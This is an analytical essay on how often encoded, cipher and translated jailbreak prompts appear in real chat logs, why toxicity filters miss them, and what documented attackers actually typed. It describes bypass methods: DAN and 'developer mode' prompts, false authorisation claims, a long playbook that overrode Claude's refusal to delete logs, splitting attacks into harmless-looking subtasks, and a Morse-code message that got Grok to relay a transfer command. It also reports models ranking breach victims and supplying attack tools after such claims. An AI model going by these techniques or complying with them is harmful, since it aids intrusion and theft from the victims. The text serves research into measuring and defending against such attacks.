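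The oldest and most widespread family consists of DAN and its close variants. A second adds an order to ignore earlier instructions, a claim that the model is running in a special "developer mode", and a demand that it make up an answer if it doesn't know one. In other families, the user asks for two characters, one of whom always contradicts the other, or places the request inside a simulated world. In one, the user claims that the conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules. Shen and colleagues do not describe any of the 11 families as relying on a cipher, an encoding or translation. They mention obfuscation as a technique jailbreak writers use, so the smaller families may contain some examples.

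A collection of shared prompts doesn't show how often they appear in real traffic, because a posted prompt may have been used by thousands of people or by none. Shen and colleagues found that 79% of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once, and that prompts which failed to spread usually disappeared soon after. The collection can also miss methods that people keep private. One family of prompts, which the researchers call "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and some users asked others not to post it publicly in case the wrong people noticed.

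Most of the shared prompts are templates to which users add their own requests. Someone who puts a request through Google Translate doesn't need a template and has little to post, so translation attacks could be fairly common in traffic and almost absent from forums. An elaborate cipher prompt, by contrast, takes work to write and is easy to pass on, so its absence from the large families is better evidence that it wasn't popular in 2023.

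### The tactics inside the prompts

The most detailed account of how people write jailbreaks comes from Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*. They started with single-turn conversations from both logs in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply. They then sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the ones that drew a harmful answer. This left about 16,850 prompts. (Encoded text could have dropped out at either step, since both depend on software being able to read it.)

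The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, marking each known tactic and describing any new ones. It found 105,438 instances, a little over six per prompt, which the researchers merged into 5,688 clusters. The nine most frequent were these:

| Cluster | Share of tactics |
|---|---|
| Specific, detailed instructions | 5.9% |
| Fictional justifications | 5.3% |
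| "Dehumanization" of the AI | 2.0% |
| Role-play as an unethical character | 1.7% |
| Detailed description of a persona | 1.4% |
| Removal of ethical considerations | 1.2% |
| Making content seem normal through a story about a competition | 1.1% |
| Assigning a sexual character | 0.9% |
| Code language using symbols | 0.9% |

The last row comes closest to ciphers but probably contains few real ones. Of the 35 tactics the researchers defined by hand, the closest is referring to harmful things by a pseudonym or in coded language. In their example, the user gives two offensive phrases short labels, then asks for a text that combines the labels. Everything is in readable English, so the model has nothing to decode. A related cluster, coded language for explicit content, ranks twentieth at 0.3%. *WildTeaming at Scale* also lists "coded language" among the most common themes in the data, which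 a reader could easily take to mean ciphers.

Translation is not among the top 20 clusters, but it appears in one example, where the user asks in English for a text in Dutch. This is not the attack that Yong and colleagues tested, because the instruction is in English and Dutch has plenty of training data.

The top 20 clusters account for only about 26% of all tactics. The other 5,668 clusters average about 14 instances each, and a cluster for Base64 or Zulu could easily be one of them. The ranking is therefore good evidence that encodings and translation were not leading methods among the prompts that passed the filters, but it can't distinguish a method nobody used from one a few dozen people used.

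### How complicated jailbreaks are

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) found hardly any difference in complexity between jailbreak attempts and ordinary chat. One might expect the attempts to look more complicated if many people were using ciphers. The researchers pooled 2.2 million conversations from six datasets. Nearly 90% came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the rest included conversations from two AI-hacking events at DEF CON, a security conference. They scored each conversation for toxicity from 0 to 1 and counted it as a jailbreak attempt if the user's side scored above 0.5, whatever the user had intended. If the reply was toxic too, they counted the attempt as successful. They found 110,229 attempts, about 5% of all conversations, and 36,288 of those attempts were successful.

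Creo and colleagues then applied 12 measures of complexity to a subsample of 103,981 conversations, including length, variety of vocabulary, how compressible the text was and how well a small language model could predict it. They compared successful attempts, failed attempts and normal conversations in pairs on each measure, which gave 36 comparisons.

The effect size they used, Cliff's delta, has a simple meaning. Take one random conversation from each of two groups, A and B. Then

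δ = P(A scores higher) − P(B scores higher)

A delta of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher, and a delta of 1 means that A always does. The average delta over the 36 comparisons was 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.085. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.016 means that A scores higher 50.8% of the time. Creo and colleagues treat any delta below 0.15 in size as negligible.

The average slightly understates how much the groups differ, because positive and negative differences cancel out and a third of the comparisons are between successful and failed jailbreaks, not with normal conversations. The largest individual differences were still small. Successful jailbreaks tended to be longer than normal conversations (δ = 0.20) and to have a less varied vocabulary (δ = −0.18). The shared jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues studied were also longer, averaging 555 tokens (the word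 fragments that models read), about one and a half times as many as the regular prompts.

This is decent evidence that the typical toxic conversation involves no elaborate construction, which fits the realists' view that attackers use easy methods, but it is poor evidence about rare methods. Base64 text is very unusual on measures such as predictability, but an encoded request may get a low toxicity score and be counted as normal. Even with correct labels, a rare method could have little effect on the results. Suppose that 1% of jailbreak attempts were in Base64 and that all of them scored higher on some measure than every normal conversation. If the other attempts scored just like normal conversations, delta would be 0.01, and Creo and colleagues would rightly call the difference negligible. The subsample also gives roughly equal weight to datasets of very different sizes, so it doesn't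 represent the traffic of any one service.

Creo and colleagues conclude more boldly that users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity. In the WildChat data, the complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant over time, while the models' replies became less toxic after an update in June 2023. But users can copy prompts instead of inventing them. The seven prompts that Zhao and colleagues counted spread this way, and a cipher prompt could spread the same way if it worked well. Creo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and warn that researchers could upset the balance by publishing sophisticated attacks.

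### The missing count

In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a larger edition of WildChat, with 3.2 million conversations, to study what people ask about digital security and privacy. They removed conversations flagged as toxic and everything not labelled as English, then read the 200 longest remaining prompts and 500 random ones. The long ones were mostly jailbreak attempts, requests for code or writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text, so the team dropped every prompt over 7,000 characters. They also dropped prompts that began with any of the jailbreak openings they had seen. These filters made sense for the study's purpose, but they removed translated attacks and probably many cipher prompts too.

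Among the 1.7 million prompts that remained, Kim and colleagues identified 14,727 about security and privacy. They read 450 of these closely and classed 31, or 6.9%, as harmful or offensive requests. This percentage can't be used to estimate how common such requests are, even among security questions, because they took 50 prompts from each of nine topics regardless of how common the topic was. Some users asked directly how to get around a restriction or how to find out about someone without that person knowing. Others gave a respectable reason, including one who wanted to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) "for educational purposes". These are the easy methods that realists expect people to use, although the filters left little chance of finding others.

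Both logs are public, so researchers could count these attacks directly. Long Base64 strings are easy to find with a pattern search, and a researcher could decode them and check whether they contain harmful requests. Most will be harmless, such as pieces of code or email attachments. Ciphers are harder to find because they may use a rule that the search wasn't designed to detect. To count translation attacks, a researcher has to decide whether a harmful request in Zulu came from an English speaker using a translation tool or from a Zulu speaker.

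If a search could recognise every cipher attack and found none in a million independent conversations, there would be 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million conversations from similar users contain one. The rate of 1 in 10 million from the earlier invented example would still be possible.

### Shares of methods and shares of messages

Researchers' interest in disguised text is easier to measure than users' interest. Obfuscation accounts for 26% of the attack types that Iyer and colleagues listed in May 2026 (132 of 507). In the user data from Jiang and colleagues, "code language using symbols" accounts for 0.9% of tactics. The two percentages count different things, so the nearly thirtyfold gap between them doesn't measure how much more attention researchers pay to disguises than users do.

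Iyer and colleagues count each kind of attack once, however many people study it or use it. GCG, an automated method that produces strings of nonsense characters, appears in 376 of their papers but counts the same as a method from a single paper. The total for a group of methods also depends on how finely the list divides it. Suppose a list has ten methods, five of which are ciphers, and users send 1,000 jailbreaks, 990 using role-play and two using each cipher. Ciphers are then half of the methods but 1% of the messages. Merging the five ciphers into one entry would reduce them to a sixth of the methods, but they would still be 1% of the messages.

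The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain. Iyer and colleagues classify an attack's technique by the defence it gets around, and they count anything meant to get past input filters as obfuscation. When they had a second AI model reclassify 200 attacks, its labels for target and technique both matched the first model's 80.5% of the time, and most of the mismatches were in technique. Obfuscation leads persuasion by only ten types, so a modest number of reclassifications could change which group comes first.

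The 0.9% is not a share of messages either. If it refers to all 105,438 tactics, it represents about 950 instances. A typical prompt that Jiang and colleagues selected contains six tactics, so if each instance came from a different prompt, the tactic appears in roughly 5.6% of the selected prompts. The two logs together hold well over a million conversations, so those 950 prompts would be less than 0.1% of them. All three percentages could be correct, but none of them measures how common ciphers are.

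## Why logs can miss encoded attacks

Chat logs are often too large for people to read in full, so studies of jailbreaks usually begin by using software to select suspicious chats. Most use a toxicity classifier or a moderation tool, which scores text for abuse and other harmful content. If that software can't interpret Base64 or Zulu, it classifies a harmful request in either one as an ordinary message, and the researchers never see it. The study then finds few encoded attacks however many there were, so its low count isn't evidence that people don't disguise their requests.

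### What the filters pass over

Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as any conversation in which the model produces harmful content, but they sort conversations by whether the user's side scores above 0.5 for toxicity. Conversations that score lower go into a group called "Normal", which holds 2,114,400 of the 2,224,629 conversations. If a user sends a request in Base64 and gets dangerous instructions in plain English, the request is unlikely to score above 0.5, so the conversation counts as normal despite the reply. The scores for LMSYS-Chat-1M came from OpenAI's moderation tool, and those for the other datasets came mostly from Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Toxicity classifiers mainly detect abusive language, so a politely worded request for a poison recipe could also count as normal.

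The selection in *WildTeaming at Scale* had more stages that could remove an encoded request. It kept only single-turn conversations, which excluded anyone who explained a cipher in one message and used it in the next. A Base64 request could pass the moderation stage if the model answered in plain English, but in the version of the attack that worked best for Wei and colleagues, the model also replied in Base64. The last stage kept a request only if Tulu2-7B gave an answer that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged harmful. This was meant to remove plain requests that even a lightly trained model refuses, but it probably also removed most Base64 requests, since even GPT-3.5 usually gave muddled replies to them.

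*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests how many encoded attacks safety classifiers could miss. The study tested two classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful English prompts, then on the same prompts disguised in 19 reversible ways, with a line of plain English naming the method.

| Form of the 100 harmful prompts | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by WildGuard |
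|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 98 | 99 |
| Base64 | 0 | 0 |
| Morse code | 0 | 0 |
| Letter shift of three places | 0 | 0 |
| ROT13 | 2 | 0 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 75 |

Twelve of the 19 methods were encodings or ciphers that rewrite every character, and neither classifier flagged more than 2% of prompts under any of them. Both did much better when the disguise left the words largely intact. This is most likely because small models cannot decode most of these methods. The general-purpose model underlying Llama Guard 3 could not decode 12 of the 19 at all, and the one underlying WildGuard could not decode 14. Zhang and colleagues also looked inside the classifiers for signs that they had detected the harmful content anyway, but the results for the ciphers were inconclusive. Even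 if the classifiers had detected it internally, a log study that relied on their flags would still miss the attack.

All the prompts in this test were in English, so its results don't cover Zulu. The test also didn't include Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation tool, so it gives no error rates for the log studies. Such rates are scarce. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which presents another safety classifier, says that most evaluations of these systems overlook encoded attacks.

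### Correcting a count

Researchers who know how often a filter errs can correct its count with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags, which are attacks that the filter catches and harmless messages that it flags by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

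The flagged share is the proportion of all messages that the filter flags. Sensitivity is the proportion of real attacks that it flags, and specificity is the proportion of harmless messages that it correctly leaves alone. Solving for prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In a hypothetical case, a filter flags 20 of every 100,000 messages and has a specificity of 99.99%. About 10 of those 20 flags are therefore harmless messages, and the other 10 are real attacks. The true number of attacks per 100,000 messages is then about 11 if the filter's sensitivity is 90%, but about 200 if its sensitivity is 5%.

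| Sensitivity | Attacks per 100,000 if specificity is 99.98% | If 99.99% | If 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 11 | 22 |
| 50% | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 5% | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| 1% | 0 | 1,010 | 2,000 |

A change of a hundredth of a percentage point in specificity can reduce the estimate to zero. At 99.97%, the formula gives a negative number of attacks. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy in police crash reports, warns that for conditions affecting about one case in a thousand, a test produces more false positives than true cases unless its specificity is nearly perfect. Testing the filter on more harmless messages reduces the uncertainty only slowly. If researchers checked 100,000 of them and found 10 false flags, the true false-positive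 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per 100,000. At 90% sensitivity, the estimate would then range from about 17 attacks per 100,000 messages down to 2.

An easier way to deal with false flags is to read the flagged messages and discard the harmless ones. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed attacks are among the unflagged messages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that when sensitivity is very low, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in it have large effects. If the filter in the example had 4% sensitivity instead of 5%, the estimate would rise from 200 to 250.

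A single sensitivity figure is also misleading if the filter catches some kinds of attack but not others. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to comments on scientific papers, acknowledges that it has to assume the same error rates throughout its data. That assumption would fail badly for jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of the plain harmful prompts and none of the Base64 ones, so a correction based on the 98% figure would add almost nothing for the Base64 prompts the filter missed.

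If a filter flags nothing, the formula gives a corrected estimate of zero or less, whatever the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 simulated conversations in which human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The same arithmetic applies to a filter that flags nothing because it cannot read Base64.

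### When readers find nothing

Researchers could read a random sample of messages themselves instead of using a filter, but the sample could still miss rare attacks. If a share π of all messages are encoded attacks, the chance that n random messages contain none is (1 − π)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when π is about 3/n. Finding no attacks in 10,000 messages therefore puts an upper limit on π of about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. At that limit, a service that handles a billion messages could be receiving up to about 300,000 encoded attacks.

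The limit is higher if the readers miss some attacks, and doubles to 6 in 10,000 if they miss half. To lower the limit to one in a million, readers who miss nothing would have to read 3 million messages without finding an attack, which is hardly practical by hand.

The same rule applies to tests of filters. If a filter flags none of 100 Base64 prompts, its sensitivity could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, so the bottom row of the table above is plausible.

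### Harmless encoded text

A search for encoded text has the opposite problem, because most of what it finds may be harmless. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a filter for AI agents, pairs risky prompts with similar-looking harmless ones. The harmless ones include a request to decode a Base64 message that reads "Hello World" and a question about why spaces appear as "%20" in web addresses. People also set each other puzzles or test whether a chatbot can crack a simple cipher.

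Developers also paste machine-made strings as part of their work. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025) searched the coding conversations in WildChat for secrets such as API keys, which work like passwords for online services. Their pattern search matched 1,380 conversations, but many of the strings were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to replace. They trained a classifier on 100,000 artificial examples to tell real keys from placeholders, and it was right 99.7% of the time on new artificial examples. It kept 209 of the real conversations, but when the researchers read them, they found genuine keys in only 111. Users had supplied the keys in 84 of those 111.

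Those 84 conversations are about 0.01% of the 837,989 in the researchers' edition of WildChat. A detector whose only mistakes were flagging all 84 as encoded attacks would have a specificity of 99.99%, the same as in the invented case. Besides API keys, developers also paste other machine-made strings, such as encoded images and file fingerprints.

An encoded message should count as an attack only after someone has decoded it and found a harmful request. Even then, the sender might be a researcher testing the model, and the text alone may not show this.

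### Detecting disguise without reading it

A detector that ignores meaning avoids the circularity, because it can flag unusual text without interpreting it. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) proposes a test that needs only a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. A tokenizer has single tokens for strings that were common in the text used to build it, including many whole English words. Encoded text contains few such strings, so the tokenizer splits it into more and shorter pieces. In one example, a 613-character passage takes 128 tokens in English (4.8 characters per token) and 294 after each letter is shifted three places (2.1 characters per token).

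Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and made five disguised copies of each, using Base64, binary code, the letter shift, reversed text and "leetspeak", which replaces some letters with similar-looking digits. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the threshold of characters per token that best separated the originals from the copies. The thresholds ranged from 2.69 to 2.92, and this test classified between 99.7% and 99.9% of the prompts correctly. It worked on strings as short as about three tokens. For messages that mix ordinary and encoded text, they propose applying the test to a small window that slides along the message.

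About five-sixths of the test prompts were disguised, but almost no messages in real traffic would be. If the test wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary messages, it would produce about 200 false alarms per 100,000 messages. If those 100,000 messages also included 10 real attacks and the test caught them all, about one flag in 21 would be correct. The sliding window could add more false alarms, because it checks many stretches of a long message and any one of them might look odd.

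The test is also less reliable for languages that tokenizers handle poorly. Zychlinski and Kainan found that Chinese and Arabic were hard to tell from disguised text, and they suggest adding a second tokenizer, such as the older GPT-2's. GPT-2's tokenizer splits many characters outside the Latin alphabet into several tokens, which makes those scripts easy to recognise. This doesn't help with languages such as Zulu and Yoruba, which use Latin letters. Zychlinski and Kainan report no tests on low-resource languages or program code, but code full of keys and other random-looking strings would presumably be flagged by mistake.

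Figures in *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) give a rough idea of the test's likely effect on African languages. With the tokenizer that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share, English averages 1.22 tokens per word, Yoruba 2.26 and Zulu 2.75. The threshold for that tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so the test would flag a Zulu message as disguised if its words averaged fewer than about 8 characters, counting spaces and punctuation. Zulu words are long, so many messages would pass, but not all. For Yoruba the cut-off is about 6.6 characters, and Yoruba words tend to be shorter, so the test could flag a large share of ordinary Yoruba messages.

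A search for unusual tokenization would miss some disguised attacks entirely. A cipher that swaps whole words according to a private list produces ordinary English words, which the tokenizer handles normally. The search would probably also miss a translation into a major European language.

Despite these flaws, the test could be a useful first step, because false alarms matter less if someone reads the flagged messages afterwards. One of the complexity measures in Creo and colleagues' study, tokens per byte of text, is very similar. A researcher could use it to look for encoded requests among the conversations that Creo and colleagues counted as normal.

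### A study that could measure prevalence

An adequate study would begin with a random sample of all the messages a service received over a stated period, including any that its safeguards blocked. Researchers would then sort the sample by form and language, not by toxicity. They could combine the characters-per-token test with pattern searches for known encodings, and separate out every message in a low-resource language. WildChat's language labels would not be accurate enough for this. WildChat labels 48,391 of the conversations with code as English, but when Khanmohammadi and colleagues removed the code and ran a language detector on the remaining text, they found only 34,478 in English.

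The next step is to turn the selected messages back into readable text, and software can do some of this. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a system that detects common disguises and reverses them before passing the text to Llama Guard. Even a cipher invented for one conversation may be fairly easy to undo, because the user usually has to explain the rule to the model, which puts the explanation in the log. For translated requests, the study would need speakers of the language, since machine translation can lose the detail that makes a request harmful.

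At least two people should then label each message independently, using written rules for what counts as a harmful request, because even careful readers miss things. When two people separately reviewed 80 of the food-ordering conversations for Zhang, Wang and Lei, they disagreed about eight. In seven of those, one reviewer had missed a real defect.

The researchers would also have to read a random sample of the messages they had not selected. Suppose they start with a million messages, select 10,000 as odd-looking, read them all and find 50 attacks. They then read 10,000 of the other 990,000 and find none. By the rule of three, up to about 300 attacks could remain among the unselected messages, so the total could be from 50 to 350. If they read 100,000 of the unselected messages and still found none, up to about 30 could remain.

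The researchers could plant copies of known attacks in the data before sorting it, then count how many the search picks out. They could measure sensitivity separately for Base64, letter shifts, invented ciphers and each language, although the results would apply only to the kinds of attack they had planted. *Counting the Uncounted* shows why it helps to narrow the data first. Its correction applies only to reports that an initial search had picked out. Of those reports, 78% were true cases, and the formula is far more stable at that rate than at one case in a thousand.

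The published estimate should also account for the possibility that one person sent hundreds of similar messages. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by randomly resampling whole papers, drawing plausible values for the classifier's error rates, and recalculating the result, repeating the process 10,000 times. A log study could do the same with users in place of papers. A company could publish the resulting range, the number of distinct users behind the attacks, and the error rates for each kind of disguise without releasing any private messages, and outsiders could then check the correction.

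## What known attackers typed

The expected-harm formula gives great weight to the few users who intend serious damage, and public chat logs contain little information about them. Since 2025, however, security researchers and AI companies have described what particular attackers asked for, sometimes publishing their prompts. Almost all of them were committing computer crime. When a model refused, they usually claimed to have permission or asked again in milder words. In the clearest case of an encoding causing a loss, someone used Morse code to move cryptocurrency, but the attack worked differently from the jailbreaks researchers test.

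### One attacker's thousand sessions

The most detailed record of a single attacker comes from the man who copied his AI agents onto someone else's server. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which the malware researchers at OALABS published in June 2026, draws on more than 1,000 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, agents that can write programs and run commands on a computer. The sessions and the files stored with them document breaches of at least 14 companies.

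His prompts were short and often vague. One read "recon this", an instruction to find out what a target's computers were running. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a commentator's blog post, quotes another, in misspelled English, asking whether an attacker has any chance of getting in. He left Claude to look for weaknesses, write code to exploit them and collect the data.

He framed every request as part of an authorised red-team exercise. In more than 1,000 sessions, OALABS found nine recorded policy violations from Claude and one from Codex. After a violation, he toned down his wording and put more stress on his claim to be authorised. According to Help Net Security, most of the blocks came when he asked how to make money from stolen data. His cover story was least plausible there, because a hired tester has no reason to sell what he finds. But he eventually got a list of options that included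 extortion, and in one session Claude ranked his victims by the projected value of their data. It is unclear from the logs whether he made any money.

The models probably refused more than ten requests. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft Campaign* reports that Codex also declined direct requests to scan live targets without authorisation, navigate the dark web and print an API key. The ten recorded violations apparently don't include every refusal made in an ordinary reply. The number of malicious sessions is also slightly uncertain, because the attacker had stolen his copy of Claude from a software developer and it still contained the developer's sessions on harmless projects. OALABS describes the 1,000 sessions as the attacker's, but if some were the developer's, the rate of blocks per malicious session was higher.

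This attacker may have been able to write in a lower-resource language without a translation tool. The researchers believe he lives in Addis Ababa, and Amharic, the working language of Ethiopia's federal government, has far less training text than English. The prompts that flyingpenguin quotes are in English. He was rarely blocked, so he had little reason to try anything else. OALABS notes that he was using older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which may have been more willing to help.

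### The Mexican government breach

Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found another attacker's conversations with Claude while searching for public traces of recent attacks. According to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions...*, one person breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The logs contain 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions.

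Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker wrote in Spanish. Spanish has abundant training text, so this was not a low-resource translation attack, and Claude refused some of the requests. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays people to find flaws in its systems. Claude objected to instructions to delete logs and command history, because a genuine bug hunter needs to document their work.

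The attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past the refusal. Hackread describes a manual of 1,084 lines that included automatic deletion of history files. Claude therefore seems to have accepted an instruction in a long document that it had rejected in conversation. Claude still refused occasionally, and the attacker rephrased. Anthropic's representative said the attacker had probed Claude continuously until something worked. The adversary view predicts this persistence, but the attacker used a false claim and a long set of instructions, not a cipher.

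Gambit published the research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a commercial reason to want attention. Some of the supposed victims also dispute the breach. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state of Jalisco denied that its networks were affected, and SC Media reports that the tax authority dismissed the claim. OpenAI said its models had refused the attacker's requests. That is hard to reconcile with Gambit's claim that OpenAI's models produced 2,597 reports on stolen server data. But Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, and its representative confirmed that the attacker had jailbroken Claude. The disputes are mostly about how much damage the attacker did, so they matter less for the question of what he typed.

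### Prompts from many attackers

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of a larger collection of prompt histories from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake.

Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time the attacker simply claimed to be allowed to do something, and the model complied. The cases that Talos describes include these:

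| Attacker | How the attacker dealt with safeguards |
|---|---|
| Builder of a tool for flooding networks with traffic | Said the devices were his own virtual machines |
| Bulk emailer | Said the addresses belonged to former users of his site |
| Probable Russian speaker building a scam chatbot | Saved a claim of authorisation in the model's long-term memory |
| Spanish speaker targeting cryptocurrency on Telegram | Switched to an "uncensored" model, which lacks the usual refusals |
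| Portuguese speaker testing Brazilian websites | Claimed to own the site or server |
| Chinese speaker breaking into live camera services | Said the work was part of a hacking contest |
| Novice looking for flaws to report | Repeated that the work was for a bug bounty |
| Operators of Hephaestus, an automated hacking toolkit | Split the work into small tasks and used neutral wording |

These methods did not always work. The model that built the traffic-flooding tool voiced suspicion and kept objecting, but only after it had supplied the basic program. The Portuguese speaker could not get the model to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but got help attacking other systems after briefly claiming to own them. The bulk emailer's model at first described his plan as close to phishing. After he said the recipients had been his own users, it reversed its assessment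 and offered an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise.

Hephaestus comes closest to disguising a request. Its operators avoided openly hostile verbs and divided each attack among more than a dozen agents, none of which had the whole objective. Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected. Decoding a Base64 prompt reveals the whole harmful request, but no single prompt in this system contained the whole plan. A search for encoded text would find none of these prompts, and a safety classifier would have to connect many ordinary-looking tasks to recognise the attack.

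Attackers also wrote in Turkish, and one kept working notes in French. Talos treated these languages as clues to where the attackers came from. Turkish and French, like Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, have plenty of training text, so the collection contains no example of an attacker switching to a low-resource language because a model had refused in English.

This is better evidence about obfuscation than most chat-log studies provide, because the prompts were collected through the attackers' mistakes, regardless of whether a toxicity classifier could read them. It can't provide a prevalence figure, because Talos calls the collection significant but does not count the attackers or prompts in it. The word "sophisticated" also leaves open the possibility that a few prompts used simple encodings. Some of the people may not have been criminals, since Talos often could not tell whether a claim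 of authorised testing was true.

### What AI companies record

A much larger Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), classifies what people used Claude for rather than how they got past its refusals. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because they had enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein summarised each account's activity and extracted the techniques from it, which gave 13,873 observations. The most common technique was malware development, with 560 accounts.

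Guru and colleagues found "Obfuscated Files or Information" in 64.7% of the accounts, or about 538. In ATT&CK, this category covers attempts to disguise malicious files and code so that security software won't recognise them. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many accounts disguised their prompts. Someone who asked Claude in plain English to help hide a virus would count, but someone who used Base64 to ask for a phishing email would count only if the activity also involved disguised files or code.

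Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations, so the sample may also underrepresent people whose prompts its classifiers could not read. Guru and colleagues gave the maximum risk score to a group that, according to Anthropic, used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets in 2025. They attribute the score to the group's chaining of many attack steps with little human involvement.

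Anthropic's August 2025 threat report includes session notes from a separate extortion case, with bracketed descriptions replacing some details. According to those descriptions, the attacker bypassed safety measures and required replies in a language other than English. The descriptions don't specify the method or the language. The attacker may simply have wanted replies in the language he read best.

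In January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Google had seen relatively few attempts to get past Gemini's refusals. In one, a group pasted in publicly available jailbreak prompts. By November, attackers were inventing cover stories. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system it had already broken into. After Gemini refused, the group claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a type of hacking contest, and got useful help. It then used the same story for phishing and other work. An Iranian group, TEMP.Zagros, posed as a student finishing a university project or as someone writing a paper.

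The 2026 reports describe similar cases. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a Chinese group, APT31, that claimed to be a security researcher trying out a tool. In May, the next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that another group, UNC2814, had told Gemini to act as a security expert, which Google calls "persona-driven jailbreaking". These are case studies without a count of all attempts, but they include failures. UNC795, a group in China that used Gemini several days a week, did not get it to produce the prohibited capabilities it wanted.

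Google's February report says APT42, an Iranian group known for phishing, uses Gemini to translate text into and out of its targets' languages. The report also describes more than 100,000 prompts apparently meant to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. A count of malicious prompts involving other languages could include both, although neither was an attempt to get past a refusal by translating the request.

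OpenAI's reports mostly describe what people used ChatGPT for. In the *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), for example, one set of accounts asked for help writing social media posts and automating logins. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and the 2026 report of the same name note that attackers often use several AI models. In some cases, ChatGPT refused to help. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), a person linked to Chinese law enforcement could not get help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

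In one case, OpenAI found that a Russian-language operator got around refusals to write malicious programs by asking for components that looked harmless separately. The operators of Hephaestus used the same method.

### Buying access on criminal forums

An attacker may not need to know a jailbreak if someone else sells access to a model that will answer harmful requests. Google monitors English- and Russian-language criminal forums, and in 2025 it found several services offering help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. Almost every notable tool advertised support for phishing. Many of the sellers offered subscriptions with extra features.

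Google found that one of these services, Xanthorox, relies on jailbroken access to other companies' models, although its sellers present it as an independent model. Customers of such a service could type ordinary requests, and its software could rewrite them before passing them on. If the software used a cipher, the customer's log would not show it, and an investigator who recovered that log might conclude that nobody had used one. The company whose model answered would have received the rewritten prompt.

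Forum advertisements are weak evidence that anyone uses a particular attack. Sellers exaggerate, and a tool can attract attention but few customers. Google and other companies that monitor these forums sell security services, so they benefit when customers worry about criminals using AI. Even a popular forum post recommending Base64 would show only that criminals were discussing it.

### A Morse code message that moved money

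On 4 May 2026, someone took tokens worth about $150,000–200,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes the attack in detail. The attack involved a second system, Bankrbot, which sends and trades tokens in response to public posts. Bankr, the service behind it, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

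The attacker reportedly began by sending Grok's wallet a membership token that expanded what the wallet could do. He then posted a payment instruction in Morse code. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, he asked Grok to translate it and pass it on to Bankrbot. Grok's public reply contained the instruction in plain English. Bankrbot treated it as a valid command and sent 3 billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB to the attacker's wallet.

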